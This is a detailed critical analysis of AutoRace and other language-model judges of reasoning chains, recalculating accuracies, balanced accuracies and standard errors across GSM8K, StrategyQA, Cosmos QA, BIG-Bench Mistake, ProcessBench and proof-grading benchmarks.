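AutoRace's mean accuracy over the six tasks is 0.86, about the same as the 0.85 for answer-only grading.

| Task | Accuracy | Recall on correct chains | Recall on incorrect chains | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| StrategyQA | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Cosmos QA | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
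| Logical deduction | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Word sorting | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The reported figures for arithmetic are inconsistent. With recall of 0.85 on the 62 correct chains and 0.90 on the 238 incorrect ones, accuracy would be 0.89, not the reported 0.85. Perhaps someone copied the accuracy into the column for recall on correct chains, as seems to have happened with answer-only grading on StrategyQA. If so, the true recall on correct chains is about 0.66 and the balanced accuracy 0.78, so AutoRace would reject about a third of the correct arithmetic chains.

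On Cosmos QA, GPT-4 accepts only 14 of the 31 reasoning chains that humans labelled correct. Hao and colleagues print the criteria for GSM8K but not for Cosmos QA, so it is hard to tell whether the criteria were too demanding or GPT-4 applied them too strictly. The labels for Cosmos QA are also the least clear of the six tasks.

Hao and colleagues report that AutoRace detects 70.4% of false-positive chains, averaged across tasks. The average weights each task equally, so GSM8K, with about ten such chains, counts as much as Cosmos QA, with 55. On logical deduction, AutoRace missed only about nine flawed chains of any kind, so it caught at least about 30 of the 39 false-positive ones. That rate is above the average, so the other tasks must average slightly less than 70%.

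AutoRace rejects 88% of flawed chains on average, but false-positive chains are harder for it to detect. One reason may be that a wrong final answer gives GPT-4 another way to detect an error. GPT-4 is not told to solve the problem, but a reply of several hundred tokens gives it room to do so.

Of the 100 StrategyQA chains with a right answer, 39 are flawed. If AutoRace catches 70% of those and accepts 72% of the 61 sound ones, it passes about 44 sound chains and 12 flawed ones. This lowers the flawed share from 39% to about 21% but rejects about 17 sound chains. That would be a useful filter for someone with chains to spare, such as a researcher choosing training data. It would be less useful for judging any one chain, since more than a third of the right-answer chains it rejects would be sound.

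### How much the list contributes

Hao and colleagues varied the number of errors behind each list, and also tried the GSM8K list on every task. The table shows accuracy.

| Task | Own list, 2 errors | Own list, 4 errors | Own list, 10 errors | GSM8K list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| StrategyQA | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
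| Cosmos QA | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Logical deduction | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Word sorting | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

The number of past errors makes almost no difference to the mean. Hao and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's existing knowledge of marking, which fills gaps in the examples. GPT-4 may add a criterion about accurate calculation even if none of the examples contains a miscalculation, and it can catch kinds of error that are missing from the list. The explanation is reasonable, but it also suggests that the past errors matter less than the description of the method implies.

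The GSM8K list gave similar results on half of the tasks. It mentions units and mathematical concepts, which have nothing to do with alphabetical order, yet GPT-4 did slightly better on word sorting with this list than with the one made for the task. The borrowed list lowered accuracy substantially only on the two commonsense tasks, by 6 points on StrategyQA and 9 on Cosmos QA. Even those drops are weaker evidence for task-specific lists than they appear, because accuracy on StrategyQA also moved by 5 points between lists drawn from different numbers of errors, and Hao and colleagues report only one list of each size. Most chains in both datasets are flawed, so a list that merely made GPT-4 more lenient would also lower accuracy. The two recalls would show whether that happened, but the paper does not give them for this test.

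The most informative comparison would keep the AutoRace prompt, including its instruction to examine every step, but remove the criteria. Another would have GPT-4 write criteria from a description of the task, without seeing any errors. Hao and colleagues report neither. The other judges they compare can't isolate the effect of the criteria, because they also use worked examples, different reply formats and different instructions. Judging from the numbers, I think a list suited to the task helps somewhat with commonsense questions and hardly at all elsewhere.

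A later study of other material, *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), does include a condition without a list. In it, Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged answers and summaries that people had already checked for claims unsupported by the source. Without a list, Sonnet accepted 81% of the faithful responses and rejected 88% of the unfaithful ones. With three yes/no checks, all of which a response had to pass, the figures were 78% and 93%. With ten checks, they were 41% and 95%. Each added check is another chance to wrongly fail a faithful response, just as each added step is another chance for a false alarm.

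Sonnet accepted 75% of the faithful responses when it read the same ten checks as a paragraph and gave a single verdict. AutoRace is similar because GPT-4 weighs the criteria in one reply. That may be why GPT-4 rejected so few sound GSM8K chains when it used six criteria.

*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Sanders, Weir and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to AutoRace. Its criteria also come from chains with wrong answers, but there are between 234 and 296 of them for each subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first tagged a chain with keywords, then checked only the criteria filed under those keywords. A chain was labelled "correct" if its final answer was right, so the results don't directly measure agreement with human readers, and a judge that rejected a chain with faulty reasoning but a right answer would be marked wrong. The shares of right-answer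 chains accepted are calculated from the published balanced accuracies.

| Subject | Right answers accepted, no list | Wrong answers rejected, no list | Right answers accepted, with list | Wrong answers rejected, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Chemical engineering | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

In coding and mathematics, the list mainly made a very lenient judge stricter. Balanced accuracy still rose in all three subjects, by 3 to 12 points. However, the judge with the list read a summary of each chain, while the judge without it read the full text. When both read the full text, the judge with the list did worse in every subject, though some of its prompts were so long that Sanders and colleagues had to shorten them. They do not report a test of summaries without a list, so part of the gain may come from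 the summaries.

### What people still have to supply

Hao and colleagues call AutoRace fully automated because nobody has to write worked examples or analyse errors for a new task. AutoRace still needs reference answers to recognise failed chains, and reference solutions for GPT-4 to compare those chains with. Many datasets include both, but for a new task someone has to write them.

A weak student model reduces the amount of writing because it takes fewer questions to produce the errors. A model that gets a share w of the questions wrong needs n / w questions on average to produce n errors. Llama 2 70B gets 24% of StrategyQA questions wrong, so it would produce four errors in about 17 questions. A model that gets 2% wrong would need 200. Every question needs an answer, but only those the model gets wrong need a full solution.

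On StrategyQA, humans accepted 10 of the 100 chains with a wrong answer. At that rate, four such chains drawn at random as examples of errors have a 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% chance of including at least one sound chain. GPT-4 is prompted to summarise the mistakes, so it would probably find fault with the sound chain too and might write a criterion that is too strict.

AutoRace has no step that would expose criteria that fail sound chains, because GPT-4 is given no sound chains when it writes the list. Asgari and colleagues added such a step for computer security reports, using checklists written by Claude. The first checklists failed nearly every correct report, often for omitting things the task had never required, such as advice on fixing a problem. Claude was then given 36 reports labelled pass or fail, along with the verdicts from its checks, and it made that advice optional. The same step would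 probably help AutoRace on Cosmos QA, but it would require labelled chains, which AutoRace was meant to do without.

### Marking schemes for single problems

Some later judges use criteria written for one problem instead of a whole task. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested this on 435 model-written proofs for 145 competition problems. For each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the reference solutions to write a marking scheme, with points for particular steps and deductions for particular gaps. Experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7 with the scheme at hand, but could give credit for other valid approaches. The table shows how often a judge came within one point of the expert grade, depending on what it received besides the problem and the proof.

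| Judge | Nothing more | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 36.0% | 50.4% | 39.7% |
| o3 | 49.5% | 65.3% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 57.0% | 74.9% | 73.2% |

The scheme improved every judge by 18 to 28 points, more than the reference solution did. Without either, o3 gave bad proofs, those in the 0–2 range, 1.7 points too many on average. For comparison, when more than one expert graded a proof, their grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

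Part of this gain comes from giving the judge the same marking scheme the experts used. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme instead, its agreement with the experts fell. A scheme can also mislead a judge. Their best judge, which combined five runs of o3, made some serious errors by giving credit to proofs that followed the scheme's structure but had a false central claim.

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and two of the researchers judged whether 100 chains met a total of 664 criteria. The model and the researchers agreed on 89.3% of the criteria, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). Where both tied a criterion to a step, they chose the same step 80.7% of the time. This is good agreement for a small judge, but each chain averages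 between six and seven criteria, so if disagreements were independent, the model and the researchers would agree on every criterion for only about 47% of chains.

On harder material, a marking scheme has not brought model judges up to the level of experts. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to six American olympiad problems, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs with expert grades. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in grade more than small ones. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. No model given the reference solution and marking scheme reached 0.70 agreement with the experts, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed better with the experts when they had neither. Ospanov and colleagues found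 that these models often could not follow the reference solution and invented content instead.

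## Comparing the scores across methods and tasks

Hao and colleagues compared AutoRace with five other graders on the same six tasks. The table gives their published accuracies. The last column, which is not in their paper, is calculated from their label counts and gives the accuracy of a grader that marks every chain incorrect.

| Task | Answer-only | SocREval | One verdict | Bare step checks | Written step checks | AutoRace | Rejecting everything (calculated) |
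|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Arithmetic | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| StrategyQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Cosmos QA | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Logical deduction | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Word sorting | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
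| Mean | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

AutoRace has the highest mean of the five judges. It has or shares the best score on three tasks and is within 4 points of the best judge on the others. Hao and colleagues also report that it does better overall than answer-only grading, with a mean of 0.86 against 0.85.

### A lead of less than one point

With another decimal place, the two means are 0.860 and 0.853, so AutoRace leads by 0.7 points. A lead that small could easily come from the particular chains in the test. If a grader has accuracy aᵢ on task i, and that task has nᵢ chains, the standard error of its mean over the six tasks is

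(1/6) × √(sum over tasks of aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) / nᵢ).

The standard error of each grader's score is about 0.009. The standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.013 if the graders' errors are unrelated, and somewhat less if they tend to misjudge the same chains. A 95% interval for AutoRace's lead therefore runs from about −0.02 to +0.03.

AutoRace's lead over answer-only grading also depends on giving each task equal weight. Across all 1,479 chains, answer-only grading agrees with the human label on 1,285 and AutoRace on about 1,284. Leaving either logical deduction or Cosmos QA out of the six-task mean puts answer-only grading ahead by a little over a point.

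AutoRace's lead over SocREval is firmer, with a gap of 4 points between their means, or about three standard errors. Most of that gap comes from StrategyQA, logical deduction and word sorting. Differences between judges on a single task are often too small to interpret. On StrategyQA, for instance, the bare step checks scored 0.83 and AutoRace 0.79, a gap of about one standard error.

These calculations only account for chance in which reasoning chains were chosen. They leave out the variation from writing a new criteria list for AutoRace, which changed its accuracy by up to 5 points on individual tasks.

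### Rejecting every chain

Most of the chains are flawed, so marking every chain incorrect gives a mean accuracy of 0.77, only 4 points below the written step checks and 5 below SocREval. This approach beats all six graders on Cosmos QA, all five judges on word sorting, and every grader except the written step checks on logical deduction.

AutoRace has a lower accuracy than this on three of the six tasks, but its verdicts can still help someone find sound chains, which a blanket rejection can't. On word sorting, it accepts about 25 of the 34 sound chains and about 35 of the 266 flawed ones, so its accuracy is about 3 points lower than that of rejecting everything. But about 42% of the chains it accepts are sound, compared with 11% of the whole set.

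### Weighting both labels equally

Balanced accuracy, which counts the two recalls equally, avoids this problem. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that it is the right measure for choosing a judge when the judge's verdicts will be used to compare models, as Hao and colleagues use AutoRace. One of their examples has 1,000 model responses, of which 8.3% break a safety rule:

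| | Violations caught | Acceptable responses passed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Judge B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Judge B has higher accuracy because it makes fewer mistakes on responses without violations, which are more common, although it misses far more violations.

Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulations. In each, they drew three judges with random error rates and five models with random violation rates, then checked which judge ranked the models most accurately. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy did so in 75.2% of the simulations, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest plain accuracy. Many of these random judges were worse than chance, so the percentages probably don't apply to real judges, but balanced accuracy should still have an advantage on skewed sets.

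Equal weighting isn't right for every purpose. A researcher with more chains than they need for training data would care more about accepting flawed chains than about losing sound ones.

The next table is calculated from the recalls that Hao and colleagues published for each human label. It leaves out six scores that seem to measure something else, as explained below.

| Grader | GSM8K | Arithmetic | StrategyQA | Cosmos QA | Logical deduction | Word sorting | Mean |
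|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| AutoRace | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| SocREval | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Written step checks | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| One verdict | 0.90 | – | 0.81 | 0.66 | – | – | – |
| Bare step checks | 0.85 | – | 0.82 | 0.45 | – | – | – |

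On balanced accuracy, answer-only grading leads AutoRace by almost 3 points. The written step checks drop the most, from a mean accuracy of 0.81 to a balanced accuracy of 0.69. On arithmetic, Cosmos QA and word sorting, they do no better than chance because they reject nearly all chains, whether sound or flawed.

The change in which method ranks first is less certain than the drop in the step checks. The gap between answer-only grading and AutoRace is about one and a half standard errors, so chance could explain it. AutoRace, which gives GPT-4 a list of criteria but no reference answers, came close to answer-only grading, which has them, but the data don't show that AutoRace is better.

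Some of the published figures are also inconsistent with each other, including AutoRace's accuracy and recalls on arithmetic. If the recall on correct chains is wrong, AutoRace's balanced mean drops to about 0.815 and its deficit grows to a little over 4 points, which would be harder to attribute to chance. If the accuracy is wrong instead, AutoRace's mean accuracy rises to 0.87.

For the written step checks, the recalls imply an accuracy of 0.87 on GSM8K (published as 0.78) and 0.79 on word sorting (published as 0.86). These differences and a smaller one on arithmetic cancel out, so the mean would still be 0.81.

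The logical deduction scores need particular caution because only six of the task's chains are sound. Answer-only grading, AutoRace, SocREval and the written step checks all accepted all six. The usual formula gives this perfect score a standard error of zero, which would mean there was no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using such formulas on small test sets and recommends alternatives such as Bayesian intervals. If every acceptance rate is assumed equally likely beforehand, six acceptances out of six give a 95% interval that starts at 59%. A standard exact method gives a lower limit of 54%, the rate at which a judge would accept all six sound chains about one time in 40. If AutoRace's true rate were 54%, its mean balanced accuracy would be almost 4 points lower.

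### Six scores that measure something else

The one-verdict prompt scores 0.90 on GSM8K but only 0.21 on logical deduction, where rejecting everything would score 0.98. The bare step checks fall to 0.33 on word sorting. These scores seem to come from a harder test where the judge must identify the first faulty step.

Tyen and colleagues gave the same two prompts to GPT-4 Turbo and published exact-location scores for the same three tasks. The table shows both papers' scores; those from Tyen and colleagues are in percent.

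| Task | Prompt | All chains: Hao / Tyen | Sound chains: Hao / Tyen | Flawed chains: Hao / Tyen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | One verdict | 0.38 / 38.33 | 0.58 / 57.69 | 0.34 / 34.27 |
| Arithmetic | Bare step checks | 0.43 / 43.33 | 0.40 / 40.32 | 0.44 / 44.12 |
| Logical deduction | One verdict | 0.21 / 21.33 | 1.00 / 100.00 | 0.21 / 20.81 |
| Logical deduction | Bare step checks | 0.75 / 75.00 | 0.83 / 83.33 | 0.75 / 74.83 |
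| Word sorting | One verdict | 0.36 / 36.33 | 0.68 / 67.74 | 0.33 / 32.71 |
| Word sorting | Bare step checks | 0.33 / 33.00 | 0.38 / 38.24 | 0.32 / 32.33 |

All 18 pairs of scores agree after rounding, and both sets contain the same inconsistency. In Tyen and colleagues' results for one verdict on logical deduction, the scores on sound and flawed chains imply an overall score of 22.4%, but the published overall score is 21.33%. In Hao and colleagues' results, recalls of 1.00 and 0.21 imply an accuracy of at least 0.22, but the reported accuracy is 0.21. Two separate runs would be unlikely to produce the same mismatch.

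The scores also make little sense as plain verdicts of correct or incorrect. On word sorting, the bare step checks would then have accepted 38% of the sound chains and 68% of the flawed ones, but a judge that rejects most sound chains should also reject most flawed ones. If these are exact-location scores, the 0.32 means only that the judge named the right step in 32% of the flawed chains. It may have rejected many of the others at the wrong step.

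Hao and colleagues don't say that they took these scores from the earlier paper, so this is an inference from matching numbers. They list token counts for both prompts on word sorting, so they may instead have run the prompts themselves and scored the replies by location. Either way, the published means of 0.56 and 0.65 combine two different measures and can't be compared with AutoRace's 0.86.

The other three tasks allow a fair comparison. These means are calculated from the published accuracies and recalls for GSM8K, StrategyQA and Cosmos QA:

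| Grader | Mean accuracy, three tasks | Mean balanced accuracy, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRace | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| One verdict | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Bare step checks | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| SocREval | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Answer-only | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Written step checks | 0.76 | 0.71 |

AutoRace's large advantage over the one-verdict prompt disappears. AutoRace is 2 points ahead on accuracy and about 1 point behind on balanced accuracy, and neither gap is large enough to rule out chance. The one-verdict prompt costs about a third as much on StrategyQA, though someone has to write three worked examples for each task.

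There are no published figures for how often GPT-4 Turbo's plain verdicts from these two prompts matched the human labels on the three remaining tasks. The closest evidence is Tyen and colleagues' test of whether a reported mistake predicts a wrong final answer. GPT-4 Turbo's weighted F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for each label, ranged from 71 to 88 on these tasks, while rejecting every chain would score 78.

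This is only a rough guide, because F1 isn't accuracy and a flawed chain of reasoning can still reach the right answer. But replacing the six doubtful cells with these scores would give the two prompts means of about 0.81 and 0.83, close to those of SocREval and the written step checks. The judges in the table probably perform much more alike than the published means suggest.

### Where AutoRace gains on the answer check

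AutoRace beats answer-only grading on three tasks and loses on three. These results track the share of flawed chains that reach a correct final answer, calculated here from the label counts.

| Task | Flawed chains with a right answer | AutoRace's accuracy minus answer-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos QA | 37% | +0.11 |
| StrategyQA | 30% | +0.03 |
| Logical deduction | 13% | +0.10 |
| GSM8K | 10% | −0.03 |
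| Word sorting | 6% | −0.08 |
| Arithmetic | 0% | −0.09 |

Part of this follows by definition, because the answer check wrongly accepts every false-positive chain. Arithmetic has almost no such chains, so a judge has almost no errors to correct and can do little except introduce new ones.

AutoRace's gain on Cosmos QA is doubtful, because rejecting every chain would produce a larger gain and answer-only grading has better balanced accuracy there. The gain on logical deduction is better supported. AutoRace rejects 97% of the 294 flawed chains, compared with 87% for answer-only grading, and both methods accept all six sound chains.

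### Why some tasks are harder to judge

The tasks differ in subject, but also in which models wrote the chains and in the rules that three different groups used to label them. Three of the sets also deliberately contain 85% wrong answers. Judges agreed with the labels more on some sets than on others, but the scores aren't enough to separate the effects of these differences, so the explanations that follow are partly conjecture.

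Most of the judges scored highest on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), where all five had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.85. Of the 99 flawed chains, 89 end in a wrong answer. GPT-4 can solve most problems at this level, so it can often reject those 89 chains without finding the faulty step.

Multistep arithmetic should be just as easy to check, yet the judges rejected many of the chains labelled correct. Some of those labels may be wrong. If AutoRace's published accuracy on this task is right, it accepted about 41 of the 62 chains labelled correct and rejected about 21. At least 17 of the 62 have a final answer marked wrong, and these may make up most of the rejected chains. That would suggest the annotators missed real mistakes. A formatting mismatch with the reference answers would not explain the rejections, because GPT-4 didn't see those answers and had no reason to reject a right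 number in an unusual format.

Results from newer models give this idea some support. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) measured exact-location scores on the chains that Tyen and colleagues had labelled. The table shows the scores of four models that reason at length before they answer.

| Model | Arithmetic | Logical deduction | Word sorting |
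|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 91.4 | 65.6 | 59.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 90.3 | 66.9 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90.7 | 78.3 | 50.7 |
| o3 | 91.0 | 82.7 | 64.3 |

All four models score about 91% on arithmetic, but their scores differ considerably on the other two tasks. Wrong or disputable labels are a likely reason why models of such different strength score about the same on arithmetic. Checking the chains where all four models disagree with the labels would show whether the labels are at fault.

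Word sorting remained difficult for all four methods. Its chains are the longest of the three sets, averaging nearly 12 steps, and the judge has to keep track of every word while the list is split and merged. No single comparison is hard, but the judge has many chances to overlook something.

Models have the same trouble when they solve long, repetitive problems themselves. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), models could reliably count how often one word appeared in a paragraph, but did much worse when they counted several words at once. The researchers suggest that the models miss a piece of information or make a mistake in one of many steps. Models probably fail in the same way when they judge a long chain of reasoning, but these results are about solving and don't prove it.

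Chain length can't fully explain the step-check results, though. Written checks accepted 14% or less of the sound chains on arithmetic and word sorting, but accepted all six on logical deduction. The logical deduction chains are longer than the arithmetic ones and shorter than the word-sorting ones. If the true acceptance rate on logical deduction were also 14%, the chance of accepting all six would be less than one in 100,000. Either that task's notation is much easier for GPT-4 Turbo to follow, or something went wrong in one of the runs.

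On commonsense questions, the judge and the annotators may also disagree about facts or about how much a chain must explain. One StrategyQA question asks whether Kublai Khan or his grandfather practised monogamy. Llama 2 wrote in one chain that Kublai Khan had a harem of 7,000 women, and AutoRace marked the number as an error. In the dataset's own reasoning, he is "said by some to have thousands of concubines". The answer is no whichever number is right, so whether the chain is judged correct depends on how much a doubtful detail should count.

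Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, is lower for commonsense than for mathematics. Calculated from the published recalls, AutoRace's kappa is about 0.81 on GSM8K, 0.54 on StrategyQA and 0.28 on Cosmos QA. *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (2024) reports a similar figure for StrategyQA. Its authors, who had the supporting facts, labelled the reasoning for 100 questions as valid or invalid, and GPT-4's labels agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.62. Two groups using different reasoning chains and labels found only moderate agreement, so the low score on StrategyQA is probably not just due to a flaw in AutoRace or in one set of labels.

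On Cosmos QA, all five judges were less accurate on explanations that people had accepted than on those they had rejected. Of the 31 explanations people had accepted, the bare step checks accepted one, the written step checks four, SocREval nine, AutoRace 14 and the one-verdict prompt 18. A judge that examines each step separately has more chances to object to an unstated assumption, which would explain why the two step-level judges were the strictest. Hao and colleagues didn't publish the judges' objections, so readers can't check whether they concerned unstated assumptions.

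Logical deduction has the highest accuracies of any task for AutoRace and the written step checks, but these accuracies almost entirely reflect how often the judge rejects flawed chains. GPT-4 Turbo's results suggest that detecting a mistake somewhere in these chains is much easier than locating it. When it gave one verdict per chain, it named the right step in only 21% of the flawed chains, yet its weighted F1 for predicting wrong answers was 86. PaLM 2 may have made several mistakes in most of these chains, in which case a judge could miss the first one, object to a later one, and still get credit for rejecting the chain.

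## How results depend on the judge and on the model that wrote the chain

Hao and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge chains from three weaker models (GPT-3, PaLM 2 and Llama 2). Both the judges and the models they grade have improved since then. A better judge should agree with people more often on the same chains, but chains from better models are harder to judge because their mistakes are subtler and their prose is more convincing. The 2024 scores could therefore be too low or too high for the models people use now.

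### Newer judges on the same chains

BIG-Bench Mistake lets researchers compare judges on the same PaLM 2 chains and human labels. The table shows exact-location scores, in percent, from von Recum and colleagues.

| Judge | Closing brackets | Logical deduction | Arithmetic | Tracking objects | Word sorting | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 35.0 | 39.8 |
| o3 | 88.7 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 64.3 | 83.7 |
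| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 38.1 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 50.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, standard version | 15.2 | 57.2 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 2.8 | 46.8 |

OpenAI's o3 scores more than twice as high as GPT-4 on average, but the comparison is not quite fair because o3 reasons at length before it replies, while GPT-4 had to name the step immediately. When GPT-4 could write out its reasoning, it reached 90.7 on tracking objects, almost level with o3. On the other four tasks, o3 beats GPT-4's best result across Tyen and colleagues' three prompts by 15 to 47 points, so most of the improvement there comes from the model.

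The two versions of Qwen3-30B are the same size, so comparing them helps show what reasoning before the reply adds. The reasoning version scores about 20 points higher on logical deduction and 23 higher on brackets, but gains almost nothing on arithmetic or tracking objects. The standard version's score of 2.8 on word sorting is probably due to a technical fault, because 34 of the 300 word-sorting chains contain no mistake, and a judge that always replied "no mistake" would score 11.3. Training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will judge well. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, another reasoning model, scores only 25.0 on logical deduction and 29.2 on word sorting, below GPT-4 on both.

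Word sorting is o3's weakest task by 18 points. Disagreement about what counts as a mistake is a more likely cause than chain length, since o3 scores 88.7 on the bracket chains, which are about twice as long. The annotators had written guidelines, but a judge without them could reasonably read the step that drops "hypochlorite" as shorthand and mark it correct.

The GPT-4 row matches Tyen and colleagues' published scores to the last digit on all five tasks, so von Recum and colleagues probably copied it instead of running GPT-4 again. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's weights, so researchers can exactly repeat the original studies only while the company still offers the same versions. Anyone can give the same chains to a different judge, but that would not reproduce the original studies.

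### Harder mathematics

ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions from 2024, sets judges the same task as BIG-Bench Mistake. People marked the first faulty step in each solution, or marked the solution as free of errors, and the judge has to do the same. The score is an F1, as Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *ReTraceQA*, explain. If c is the share of correct chains that the judge accepts, and l is the share of flawed chains in which it names the right step, then

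F1 = 2 × c × l / (c + l).

ProcessBench's F1 is the harmonic mean of c and l, which stays close to the lower of the two. With c = 0.90 and l = 0.39, F1 is 0.54, while the ordinary average would be 0.645. A judge that accepted every chain would get an F1 of 0. ProcessBench F1 scores are therefore not comparable with balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on finding the right step.

According to *ExComm* (2026), the ProcessBench researchers found that models such as o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, agreed closely with the human annotators when given a simple prompt. More recent judges can do very well on solutions of this kind. For *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), researchers checked their judge on 200 chains before relying on it. It accepted 97 of the 100 sound chains and identified the exact faulty step in 85 of the 100 flawed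 ones, for an F1 of 0.91. In another nine, it was off by one step.

Proofs are a harder test because there is no final answer to compare. Dekoninck and colleagues collected 5,062 competition proofs, of which human graders labeled 43% correct and the rest incorrect. GPT-5 agreed with these labels on 90.8% of the proofs used to test judges. About a tenth of the collection had two human graders, who agreed with each other on 90.4% of those proofs.

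These two figures are close but measure slightly different things. The 0.904 is the agreement between two human graders, either of whom can be wrong. If each is wrong on a share p of proofs, independently of the other, they agree on (1 − p)² + p² of them, so an agreement of 0.904 means that p is about 5%. If the labels used to test GPT-5 also contain 5% errors, then to match 90.8% of them GPT-5 would have to be right about 95% of the time, the same as a human grader. This supports Dekoninck and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-5 judges about as well as people do.

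The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. Most disagreements between the graders arose because one had overlooked a mistake. Such mistakes are probably easier for others to overlook too, including GPT-5. If GPT-5 and the graders often miss the same mistakes, they will agree that some wrong proofs are correct, and both will look more accurate than they are.

Judges do much worse on a later set of university-level proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts with doctoral training in mathematics labeled 888 proofs written by language models. The table gives the results for five judges, with the last column calculated from the first two.

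| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with a sound explanation | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

The judges differ more in strictness than in balanced accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 accepts nearly every valid proof but also most of the invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 rejects valid proofs about as often as it accepts invalid ones. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections come with a wrong or incomplete explanation, so scoring only its verdicts credits it with finding faults it did not properly identify.

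These scores are lower partly because of how Kong and colleagues chose the proofs. They had a smaller model judge each proof several times and kept only those on which its verdicts varied, which removed the proofs that were easy to judge. The mathematics is also more advanced than in the competition proofs, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

Even the best judge, GPT-5.5, can be too strict. It rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of those cases it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission or unusual notation, as a serious error. The experts marked a proof invalid only if it had a fatal error, not one that a small correction would repair. Yeadon and colleagues counted any false claim in a physics solution as a flaw, and some of GPT-5.5's rejections might have been correct under that rule.

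Kong and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.21) between how well models wrote proofs and how well they judged them overall. They compared 11 models on 31 problems that had scores for both tasks. The better provers tended to reject more of the invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) but also to accept fewer of the valid ones (−0.49).

Training on human labels helped more. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert annotations, along with valid proofs they made by repairing faulty ones. They accepted a proof only if the model approved it in all eight runs. On 94 proofs held back from training, this judge accepted 79% of the valid proofs and rejected 85% of the invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 63% and rejected 80%. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a smaller judge can beat a much stronger model once it has learned the experts'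 standard for a valid proof.

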